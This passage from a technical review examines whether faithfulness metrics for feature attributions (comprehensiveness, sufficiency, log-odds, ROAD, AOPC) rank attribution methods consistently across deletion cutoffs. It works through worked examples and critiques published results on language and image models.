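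The training gives small cutoffs little weight because only about one random cutoff in ten falls below 10%. If the best small set conflicts with the best larger ones, averaging over all cutoffs tends to favour the larger sets. In the synonym example, the ordering a, b, c likewise has a better mean than c, a, b.

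## Do comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds flip at the same cutoff?

In an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency flip at the same cutoff. Keeping the top k% means deleting everything else, so the two scores always add up to the same total:

$$\text{sufficiency}(k) = \text{total drop} - \text{comprehensiveness}(k)$$

The total drop is the fall in probability when every word is removed, which is 0.77 in the ten-word review. At 20%, method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.33 and a sufficiency of 0.44, and B has 0.24 and 0.53, so A is better on both. At 30%, A has 0.34 and 0.43 and B has 0.36 and 0.41, so B is better on both. The two scores add up to the total drop, which is the same for every method, so a method that leads on one score always leads by the same amount on the other. This also holds for averages over a data set.

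*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, in a linear model, the attribution methods with the best possible deletion curve also have the best possible insertion curve, which tracks the output as features are added back to an empty input.

Logistic regression is a partial exception. On any single input, a top set with a larger combined contribution does better on both scores, so the scores still flip together. But converting the sum to a probability can shrink the gap between two methods more in one test than in the other, so averages over several inputs can flip at different cutoffs.

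### Synonyms reverse the ranking

When words overlap in meaning, the two scores can disagree even on a single input. In the earlier example, either synonym, a or b, supplies 0.6 of the score, and c supplies 0.2. The table gives both scores for the three possible orderings.

| Order | Comprehensiveness, 1 word | Comprehensiveness, 2 words | Sufficiency, 1 word | Sufficiency, 2 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
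| a, b, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

At a cutoff of one word, the ordering c, a, b does better than a, b, c on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. At two words, both results are reversed. Both rankings flip between one word and two, but in opposite directions, so the two metrics rank the orderings differently at both cutoffs.

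Because the synonyms can stand in for each other, an ordering scores better on comprehensiveness when they are adjacent and better on sufficiency when c comes right after the first synonym. The order a, c, b puts c between them, and it ties for the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness at both cutoffs.

Words that contribute only in combination produce the opposite result. Suppose a and b are "not" and "bad", which contribute 0.6 together and nothing separately. Deleting either word removes the full 0.6, and keeping either one alone adds nothing. At one word, the ranking a, b, c wins on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2), and c, a, b wins on sufficiency (0.6 against 0.8). At two words, both results reverse.

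Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent, meaning that the two measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. One example is enough to prove this, so the result does not show how often the measures conflict in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the two measures can conflict without either being faulty, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should tell us about the model. In the synonym example, it could mean that the chosen words were necessary for the prediction or that they were sufficient for it. Only the second is true of the top set {a}.

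### The same k deletes different amounts

At k = 20%, the comprehensiveness test deletes 20% of the input and the sufficiency test deletes 80%. They delete equal amounts only at k = 50%. The more of the input is deleted, the less it resembles the model's training data, so this problem is worst for sufficiency at small cutoffs and for comprehensiveness at large ones. If two sufficiency curves cross at k = 10%, the model receives only a tenth of the text at that point, and the crossing may depend more on how the model handles fragments than on the quality of the orderings.

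A range of cutoffs that suits one test can be a poor fit for the other. In an experiment on long texts, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses cutoffs from 1% to 5%, partly to avoid inputs with too little text left. This works for comprehensiveness, which masks at most 5% of the tokens, but it leaves too little text for sufficiency, which keeps only the selected 1% to 5%.

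Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, limit how much both tests remove. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. One test then removes randomly chosen features from the top-ranked group, and the other removes them from the rest, each up to that same share of the input. For a 100-word text with a 10% limit and k at 20%, the first test removes at most ten of the top 20 words and the second removes at most ten of the other 80.

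To check this procedure, Zheng and colleagues added progressively more random error to an attribution method, so that they knew the correct ranking of the resulting versions. On images, time series and text, their scores recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did. The procedure has two limitations. Removing ten of the bottom 80 words does not test whether the top 20 are enough on their own, and the scores apply to the fine-tuned copy instead of the original model.

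### Log-odds and comprehensiveness differ only in averages

Comprehensiveness and the log-odds score use the same deletion, so they always rank methods the same way on a single input, provided that the replacement rule is the same. If $p$ is the original probability and $q$ is the probability after deletion, comprehensiveness is $p - q$ and the log-odds score is $\log(q/p)$. Since $p$ is the same for all methods, a lower $q$ improves both scores. The two rankings therefore flip at the same cutoff on each input, whether or not the model is additive.

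Averages over several inputs can disagree:

$$\text{mean comprehensiveness} = \overline{p} - \overline{q}$$

$$\text{mean log-odds score} = \overline{\log q} - \overline{\log p}$$

The bars denote averages over the data set. Comprehensiveness ranks methods by the mean of the remaining probabilities, while the log-odds score uses the mean of their logarithms. Taking logarithms gives far more weight to inputs where the probability falls almost to zero.

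In an invented example with two inputs, both original probabilities are close to 1. Methods E and F leave these probabilities after deletion:

| k | E leaves | F leaves | Comprehensiveness: E | Comprehensiveness: F | Log-odds: E | Log-odds: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 and 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.50 | −1.75 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.50 and 0.01 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.745 | 0.80 | −2.65 | −1.61 |
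| 30% | 0.40 and 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.795 | 0.95 | −2.76 | −3.00 |

E leads on both comprehensiveness and log-odds at 10%, and F leads on both at 30%. At 20%, F leads on comprehensiveness but E still leads on log-odds. The comprehensiveness ranking therefore flips between 10% and 20%, and the log-odds ranking flips between 20% and 30%.

E's lead on log-odds at 20% comes entirely from the second input, where it leaves the original answer with a probability of 0.01. If that probability were 0.0001 instead, E's average log-odds score would improve by 2.3, but its comprehensiveness would rise by only 0.005. A log-odds comparison can therefore depend on a difference few people would care about, such as whether the model's confidence in its original answer fell to 1% or to 0.01%.

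### Disagreement at a fixed cutoff of 20%

Sanyal and Ren report all three scores at k = 20% for three language models and three sets of film reviews. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), has two variants, Greedy and MaxCount, which differ in how they choose the words along the path. The table shows two of the nine combinations of model and data set, with three of the six methods for each.

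| Model and data | Method | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | Integrated gradients | −0.738 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | DIG-Greedy | −0.756 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | DIG-MaxCount | −0.826 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| BERT, IMDb | Gradient times input | −0.731 | 0.102 | 0.231 |
| BERT, IMDb | Integrated gradients | −0.641 | 0.107 | 0.295 |
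| BERT, IMDb | DIG-Greedy | −1.152 | 0.221 | 0.240 |

For RoBERTa, each of the three scores ranks the three methods in a different order. Integrated gradients does better than DIG-Greedy on comprehensiveness but worse on log-odds and sufficiency. The lead on comprehensiveness is only 0.004, and the table has no margins of error. Log-odds and comprehensiveness also use different replacement rules here, so the disagreement between them may not come from the averaging.

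The conflict is larger for BERT on IMDb, where DIG-Greedy has more than twice the comprehensiveness of gradient times input but slightly worse sufficiency.

Among the six methods, the same one ranks first on both log-odds and comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations, but on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in only four. This fits the theory, since log-odds and comprehensiveness both measure the effect of removing the top words, while sufficiency measures the effect of removing the rest.

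Sanyal and Ren write that, on every metric, DIG outperforms the older methods in eight of the nine combinations. Their tables do not support this claim for sufficiency. With BERT, older methods have the best sufficiency on all three data sets. Gradient times input is best on IMDb, and GradShap, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, is best on the other two.

They varied k only for DistilBERT on SST-2, so their results do not show whether the conflicts for RoBERTa and BERT persist at other cutoffs. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a similar conflict in EvalAttAI, an earlier evaluation framework in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, and vice versa.

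### Can a better replacement rule make the tests agree?

Besides redundant words, another possible cause of conflict is the way experimenters fill in deleted pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this caused much of it. On images, they compared removing the most relevant pixels first, which is the deletion test, with removing the least relevant first, which is the keep-only test in reverse order. They measured the classifier's accuracy instead of its probability for one class.

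Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (another gradient method), and three noise-averaged versions of each. In some runs they retrained the classifier on the altered images, as the earlier ROAR (Remove and Retrain) procedure does. When they retrained it and gave every removed pixel the same fixed value, the two orders of removal gave conflicting rankings. SmoothGrad, one of the noise-averaged versions of integrated gradients, was the worst of the four integrated-gradients methods when they removed the most relevant pixels first, and the best when they removed the least relevant first.

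Rong and colleagues trace this conflict to information leakage. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the deletion test leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained classifier can infer the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the test gives the method a poor score.

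They describe the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write $x'$ for the altered image, $C$ for its class and $M$ for the mask, the pattern of removed pixels:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but it disappears if the mask is easy to recover from the altered image, for example because every removed pixel has the same value.

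Rong and colleagues showed that the leak can be large by training a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With SmoothGrad's masks it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on full images. Because leakage raises accuracy, it counts against a method when the most relevant pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first. This would explain how SmoothGrad could rank worst in the first test and best in the second.

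Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the holes harder to detect. It estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise. With this imputation, SmoothGrad came first among the four integrated-gradients methods in both orders of removal.

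Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD (Remove and Debias). On CIFAR-10, it took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. The table shows the rank correlation between the two removal orders, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Data set | Classifier | Fixed value | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
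| Food-101 | Retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food-101 | Not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, rankings that had been unrelated became broadly similar under the new replacement rule. On Food-101, which has larger photographs of dishes, the rule helped only when the model was retrained. Without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to be used, the agreement disappeared. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the Food-101 curves were often so close that small differences could change the ranking.

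Leakage is also a less convincing explanation when nobody retrains the classifier, because the classifier could not have learned what the shapes of the holes mean. The improvement on CIFAR-10 without retraining may instead occur because filled-in images look more like real ones. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. The synonym example supports this view, because its two rankings conflict even though nothing leaks.

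### ROAD on other models and data

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight attribution methods in a wider range of settings, with 26 test cases covering six image classifiers, four data sets and both orders of removal. They ranked the methods by the area under each curve, so their results concern whole curves, not single cutoffs. With ordinary pixel removal, they compared the rankings from the two orders on nine pairs of classifier and data set. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.8, their threshold for a strong correlation.

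Duan and colleagues then applied ROAD to two of these pairs, again with both orders. None of the four resulting rankings correlated strongly with another, and they conclude that ROAD does no better than simple baselines on more varied models and data. They also object that filling in a pixel is not the same as removing it, because the filled-in value can still influence the prediction.

This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it may appear. Four rankings make six pairs, and only two of those pairs compare the two orders of removal on the same classifier and data. The other four involve different classifiers and data sets, and ROAD was never designed to make rankings agree across those. Duan and colleagues also set a high threshold. They call a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate and anything lower weak, so even ROAD's 0.58 on CIFAR-10 would count as weak. Rong and colleagues' own Food-101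 results are stronger evidence that the improvement does not carry over to other data.

Duan and colleagues' alternative is Meta-Rank, which combines the rankings from all 26 cases. For each pair of methods, it converts the share of cases in which one beats the other to log-odds. It then scores the methods so that the differences between scores match these log-odds. Gradient times input comes first with 2.32, ahead of integrated gradients with 2.07. The combined score depends less on any one setting, but it merges the two orders of removal, so it doesn't show whether a method is good at one and poor at the other.

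### Correcting predictions on masked inputs

Researchers can correct the model's output instead of changing the replacement rule. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions when parts of an input are missing, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour is still visible.

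Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small correction to its raw class scores, the numbers that it converts into probabilities:

1. Remove random parts of many inputs and record the model's raw scores, $z$, for each altered input.
2. Replace $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets.
3. Choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on the altered input matches the model's original prediction on the full input as closely as possible.

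With four classes, as in the brain scans, the correction has only 20 parameters. Because the size of the bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction removed. In their experiments on images, text and tables, separate corrections reduced the bias more than a single one.

Comparing comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the same k requires a different correction for each. At k = 20%, comprehensiveness needs the correction for inputs with 20% missing, and sufficiency needs the one for inputs with 80% missing. A single correction for all inputs could leave more bias in one test than in the other.

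In the brain-scan experiment, which used a single correction, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) had better sufficiency with the corrected model than with the original. The correction also lowered comprehensiveness, which Sridhar and colleagues call sensitivity. They interpret the decrease as a sign of a more robust model, but in ERASER's terms it counts against the attribution method. Both changes would be expected if missingness bias had been adding to the fall in probability in both tests.

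Sridhar and colleagues used the corrected model both to generate the LIME and SHAP explanations and to test them, so the better sufficiency may come partly from different explanations and partly from a less biased test. They did not examine whether the correction brings the rankings from the two tests closer together. MCal requires access to the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models do not provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

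## Where have rankings flipped in published experiments, and where have they held?

In published experiments, some methods lead at a small k and fall behind at a larger one, while others lead at every cutoff tested. The table summarises six experiments that varied the cutoff. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, a comparison of four attribution methods on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set goals and pursue them.

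| Study | Main comparison | Cutoffs | As the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Occlusion and integrated gradients, BERT on Yelp reviews | 1 to 10 of about 30 tokens, 2 to 80 of about 120 | Flip |
| Sanyal and Ren | DIG and integrated gradients, DistilBERT on SST-2 | From about 5% | Tie, then a growing gap |
| Lu | Shapley values with and without reweighting, BERT on five data sets | 10% to 50% | No flip |
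| Aghababaei and colleagues | Integrated gradients against DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a RoBERTa-based model on four data sets | A range of shares, on texts of 1 to 64 tokens | No flip |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Two ways of ranking the internal components of GPT-2 Large | From a tiny share of components upwards | Flip |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* | LIME and six other methods, an image classifier on skin photographs | Attribution values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | Flip, but with a different kind of cutoff |

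### Occlusion and integrated gradients on Yelp

Yin and colleagues trained BERT to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and plotted comprehensiveness for five attribution methods on two groups of reviews. They removed 1 to 10 tokens (about 3% to 33%) from reviews of 25 to 35 tokens, and 2 to 80 tokens (about 2% to 67%) from reviews of 115 to 125 tokens.

When Yin and colleagues removed only a few tokens, occlusion led. As they removed more, integrated gradients gradually caught up and passed it. They do not state the cutoff at which this happened or how many reviews each group contained.

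Their summary table doesn't show the crossing because it averages comprehensiveness over cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. On 200 Yelp reviews of all lengths, the average is 0.480 for occlusion and 0.417 for integrated gradients. From these averages alone, a reader would conclude that occlusion is the better method. Occlusion can have the higher average despite the crossing if the crossing comes late, or if its early lead is larger than its later deficit.

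The same figure contains another flip, in a test that Yin and colleagues call sensitivity. The test keeps every token and measures how much the numerical representations of the top-ranked tokens must change before the model's prediction changes. A smaller change is better because it means the prediction depends heavily on those tokens.

Occlusion again led for small sets of tokens but lost to VaPGD for larger ones. VaPGD, one of Yin and colleagues' own methods, searches for the small change to the whole text that most lowers the model's confidence, then scores each token by how far it moved. VaPGD also has the better average in the summary table, at 1.022 against 1.135 for occlusion. In the other test, the method that led for small sets had the better average.

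### Flips that nobody plotted

Occlusion's lead at the smallest cutoff is almost guaranteed, because its scores and a one-token deletion test measure the same fall in probability. In this experiment they differed only in the replacement, which was a vector of zeros for occlusion and a padding token for the test. If the replacements had matched, no method could have beaten occlusion at one token.

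This makes it possible to detect flips without seeing the curves. If another method has a higher average comprehensiveness than occlusion over larger cutoffs, it must be ahead at one of them at least. Its curve must then have crossed occlusion's somewhere above one token. Yin and colleagues report averages for BERT and for a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Besides Yelp, they used SST-2 and AGNews, a set of news articles:

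| Model and data | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.498 | 0.420 | 0.562 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.480 | 0.417 | 0.511 |
| BERT, AGNews | 0.233 | 0.284 | 0.461 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.378 |
| BiLSTM, AGNews | 0.513 | 0.657 | 0.591 |

At least one of the other two methods has a higher average than occlusion in all six rows. LIME does in five rows and integrated gradients in four. The leads for the BiLSTM on SST-2 are only 0.011 and 0.014, so the difference in replacement rule could explain them. The leads on AGNews are much larger, up to 0.228.

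This detection method misses some flips. For example, integrated gradients has the lower average for BERT on Yelp, but the plotted curves cross.

Many of these crossings may lie below the lowest cutoff included in the averages. For a Yelp review of average length (about 120 tokens), a 10% cutoff removes 12 tokens. If LIME overtakes occlusion at the third token, a sweep from 10% to 50% would show LIME ahead throughout.

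### The same pattern in short texts

Aghababaei and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a sequential variant, which moves one word at a time from the neutral input to the real text instead of all the words together. They found a flip that depends on text length, and occlusion's advantage at one token probably explains it.

With the cutoff fixed at 20%, the sequential variant had better comprehensiveness only on texts of up to about ten tokens. It never had an advantage on sufficiency.

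The sequential variant is equivalent to occlusion. The scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the neutral one. If only one word changes between the two inputs, that word's score is the whole difference. This is the change in output when that word alone is replaced, which is what occlusion measures.

A cutoff of 20% removes two tokens from a ten-token text and one from a five-token text. A word-by-word method should do best when so few tokens are removed. In a 40-token tweet, one or two tokens are only 2.5% to 5% of the text, and Aghababaei and colleagues mention no lead for the sequential variant at cutoffs that low. They also computed the variant more coarsely on the longer texts, with 50 steps along each path instead of 300, because it was about ten times slower than the ordinary method.

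Unlike ERASER, they use the absolute change in the model's output for their scores, so a deletion that raises the agency rating counts as much as one that lowers it. They also rank words by the absolute value of each word's attribution score. If they had kept the signs, the methods' curves might have crossed at a different k.

### Rankings that held

In the same experiment, GradientSHAP (also called GradShap) and DeepLIFT did worse than integrated gradients at every cutoff. Aghababaei and colleagues report that this held for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, across tweets, film reviews, personal stories and very short posts. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity on the real input with its activity on a neutral input, and passes the differences back to the words.

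This result may depend on the model, which is based on RoBERTa. Sanyal and Ren also found that integrated gradients had better comprehensiveness than GradShap with RoBERTa on all three of their data sets, at a cutoff of 20%. With BERT, integrated gradients did worse on two of them, scoring 0.107 against GradShap's 0.190 on IMDb and 0.203 against 0.235 on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. A ranking can therefore hold at every cutoff for one model but be reversed at 20% for another.

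In Sanyal and Ren's sweep over k, the gap between DIG and integrated gradients changed, but the ranking did not flip. They varied the cutoff for DistilBERT on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 and plotted all three scores for integrated gradients and both variants of DIG. DIG and integrated gradients were level at about 5%. DIG scored better at larger cutoffs, and on at least one of the scores its lead grew with k before levelling off. At 20%, the better variant of DIG had a log-odds score of −1.259, against −0.950 for integrated gradients.

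An SST-2 sentence has about 19 tokens, so a cutoff of 5% removes roughly one word. The tie at 5% suggests that both methods usually put an equally important word first. Sanyal and Ren conclude that integrated gradients may be as good as DIG at finding the top 5% of words but ranks the later ones less accurately.

The sweep covers one of their nine combinations of model and data set, and not one where a flip was especially likely. At 20%, DIG's lead in comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST-2 was 0.062. In the three RoBERTa combinations the two methods were much closer:

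| RoBERTa on | Integrated gradients | Better variant of DIG |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| IMDb | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.149 | 0.148 |

On SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, a shift of a few thousandths would be enough to reverse the order.

Lu's broader sweep, from 10% to 50%, compares four ways of estimating Shapley values. Each must replace the words it leaves out. The random version takes replacements from another text, and the conditional version uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context.

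Lu then adds a reweighted form of each, because a substitute word can itself favour one class and distort the estimate. The reweighting reduces the influence of the altered text when this happens.

With BERT, the reweighted form of each version always did better than the original, on all five data sets and all three scores. That makes 30 comparisons without a reported flip. Lu also repeated the tests at 20% with five runs, to see how much the results varied. The table shows comprehensiveness with BERT:

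| Data | Random | Random, reweighted | Conditional | Conditional, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.388 ± 0.008 | 0.553 ± 0.007 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 0.464 ± 0.007 |
| SNIPS | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.332 ± 0.007 | 0.232 ± 0.007 | 0.310 ± 0.006 |
| 20Newsgroup | 0.471 ± 0.006 | 0.701 ± 0.012 | 0.530 ± 0.018 | 0.595 ± 0.015 |

SNIPS contains short spoken commands, and 20Newsgroup contains longer messages on 20 topics. In every row, the gain from reweighting is several times the variation between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to reverse it at nearby cutoffs.

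The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. On SNIPS, all four versions scored between −0.002 and 0.006, because the top 20% of words were almost enough to reproduce the original prediction. Some versions differ by only about 0.002, so their order at this cutoff is uncertain and a flip between them would mean little.

Lu's results also don't rule out flips between the random and conditional versions. Lu writes that the reweighted conditional version "can outperform" the plain random one on SNIPS and 20Newsgroup, which leaves open whether it does so at every cutoff. A 20Newsgroup message has 143 words on average, so even the lowest cutoff removes about 14 words, and the sweep does not test which version is best at finding the first few.

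### Large language models

Jantsch and colleagues provide recent evidence from larger models, though they report most of it as areas under curves. Their method, layer-wise target propagation (LTP), runs the model once and traces the answer token's score back through the layers to the input tokens. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters.

Both the deletion test and the keep-only test replaced tokens with zeros and measured the remaining probability of the correct next token at a range of cutoffs.

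The table shows the area under each curve for LTP and two ways of using attention scores. Known 1000 is a set of factual statements for the model to complete.

| Data | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Keep-only (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1000 | LTP | 5.79 | 33.88 |
| Known 1000 | Attention, last layer | 5.26 | 24.83 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | LTP | 17.73 | 92.51 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | Attention, mean of all layers | 17.06 | 89.46 |
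| IMDb | LTP | 69.34 | 99.51 |
| IMDb | Attention, last layer | 79.68 | 91.57 |

On Known 1000 and SQuAD, the ranking of methods by area differs between the two tests. The two deletion areas on SQuAD differ by 0.67, which could mean that the curves stay close together or that they cross and their differences nearly cancel. Jantsch and colleagues describe no crossing between methods that rank input tokens. Their results for this model neither demonstrate a flip between such methods nor rule one out.

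They do describe a flip between methods that rank the model's attention heads and neurons. The test is the same, except that it switches off parts of the model instead of parts of the text. On GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller language model, they compared LTP with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component.

LTP restored the model's original prediction with fewer components than any other method, but attribution patching overtook it when larger shares of the components were kept. Those larger shares make up most of the range, so attribution patching has the larger keep-only area (230.65 against 191.11 on Known 1000). The areas alone don't show that LTP was better at finding a small set.

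The deletion test did not distinguish these two methods. Both have a deletion area of 0.00, which means that removing even a very small share of the top components reduced the probability to almost nothing. The methods therefore tie at every larger cutoff.

The results for Llama imply a similar crossing. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names mentioned earlier in it. LTP found the relevant components much earlier than the other methods. With about 0.001% of components in place, the probability of the right name rose above 140% of its value in the full model. It then fell as Jantsch and colleagues restored components that work against the right answer.

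A simple ranking of attention heads by the strength of their activity had a slightly larger keep-only area than LTP, 93.07 against 86.87, so it must have been ahead of LTP at some of the larger cutoffs. A sweep that started at 1% would miss all of LTP's rise.

Changing the model can also change the order of the areas. Jantsch and colleagues write that results on other models reproduce the same ordering, but their tables contain exceptions. For input tokens on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, LTP has a combined score of 15.83 and DePass has 20.50. On IMDb with Llama-2-7B, LTP has 26.32 and mean attention has 31.85. All these results come from single runs.

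### A threshold on attribution values

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* contains the clearest published table of rankings that change with a threshold, but the threshold is an attribution value rather than a cutoff fraction. The experiment tested seven methods on 500 skin photographs, with a classifier that separates melanoma from other conditions. It rescaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1, selected the pixels above a threshold, and compared the selected region with an outline of the lesion.

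The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
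| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

XRAI scores whole regions of an image, and Grad-CAM uses the activity of one of the classifier's inner layers. LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Between the lowest and highest thresholds, 5 of the 21 pairs of methods change order, and three of those pairs include LIME.

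LIME rises in the ranking only because the other methods' scores fall while its own stays the same. The paper says LIME's score is constant because LIME scores whole patches of the image. That explanation is incomplete, because patches with different scores should still drop out one by one as the threshold rises. The LIME maps probably contained only two values, one for selected patches and one for the rest.

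These flips do not carry over to deletion tests, partly because the experiment deletes nothing. It measures how well a map agrees with an outline of the lesion, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If the classifier relied on the surrounding skin, a faithful map would score poorly.

The other reason is that a threshold on values selects a different number of pixels for each method. Suppose that one map gives five pixels the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and that another map squares these values. Both put the pixels in the same order. If the lesion covers the first three pixels, the scores are:

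| Threshold | Pixels selected by the original map | Score | Pixels selected by the squared map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

The ranking flips between 0.3 and 0.5, even though a deletion test would give both maps the same score at every k. Some published flips may therefore reflect how each method distributes its values rather than which pixels it ranks highest.

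The paper's headline figure is a swing of more than 235 percentage points due to the choice of threshold. This figure compares a method's score at one threshold with the area under that method's own curve, so it does not measure a change in ranking. For ordinary integrated gradients, the area is 32.9% below the score at 0.3 and 202.7% above the score at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 points, yet the method ranks last at all three thresholds. The swing is large mainly because the score at 0.7 is only 0.020.

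LIME's score is 0.1565 at every threshold, but the paper reports an area 10% lower because the area calculation doesn't divide by the range of thresholds. The thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95, a range of 0.9, so the area is 0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.141. Dividing by 0.9 would give the average score and remove the discrepancy. It would not change the order of the methods, since it would raise every area by the same proportion.

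### How often do rankings flip?

None of these studies measures how often rankings flip, and the published cases cannot supply a rate because authors choose which sweeps to print. Yin and colleagues present their Yelp curves as an example, and Sanyal and Ren chose one combination out of nine. This selection could make flips look more or less common than they are. Authors have a reason to print a sweep if their method leads throughout, but also if it leads only at larger cutoffs, as VaPGD does in the sensitivity test.

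The absence of a reported flip is also weak evidence that none occurred. Comparing five methods gives ten pairs, and authors usually describe only the one or two that interest them, so a flip between two mediocre methods is unlikely to be mentioned.

The rankings held in Sanyal and Ren and in Lu, where a method was compared with its own refinement. Two such methods share most of their mistakes, so a correction that helps at one cutoff may well help at others. Zhou and Shah's search also stayed ahead of existing methods at every depth, but it had optimised the test score directly. The flips on Yelp and in GPT-2 Large were between methods that calculate importance in different ways. These are only a handful of comparisons, but they suggest that a win at one cutoff is least likely to hold at other cutoffs when the methods have little in common.

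## Does averaging over cutoffs settle the ranking?

Averaging over several cutoffs gives each method a single score, but the winner can still depend on which cutoffs go into the average. Experimenters have to choose a grid of cutoffs and how to weight them, instead of choosing one k.

### From image regions to text

The average comes from research on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared three ways of making heat maps for image classifiers. They ranked the regions of each image by importance, altered them one after another, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall over all the steps:

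$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. The best of the three methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network while keeping the total constant.

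Experimenters often compute AOPC for other orders of removal too. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, removes the most important features first, the least important first, and in random order. The gap between the first two curves also serves as a score, and a random ordering scores about zero.

DeYoung and colleagues adapted AOPC to texts of very different lengths by using percentages instead of single steps. ERASER's cutoffs are 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and its formula for comprehensiveness is

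$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_{ik})_j$$

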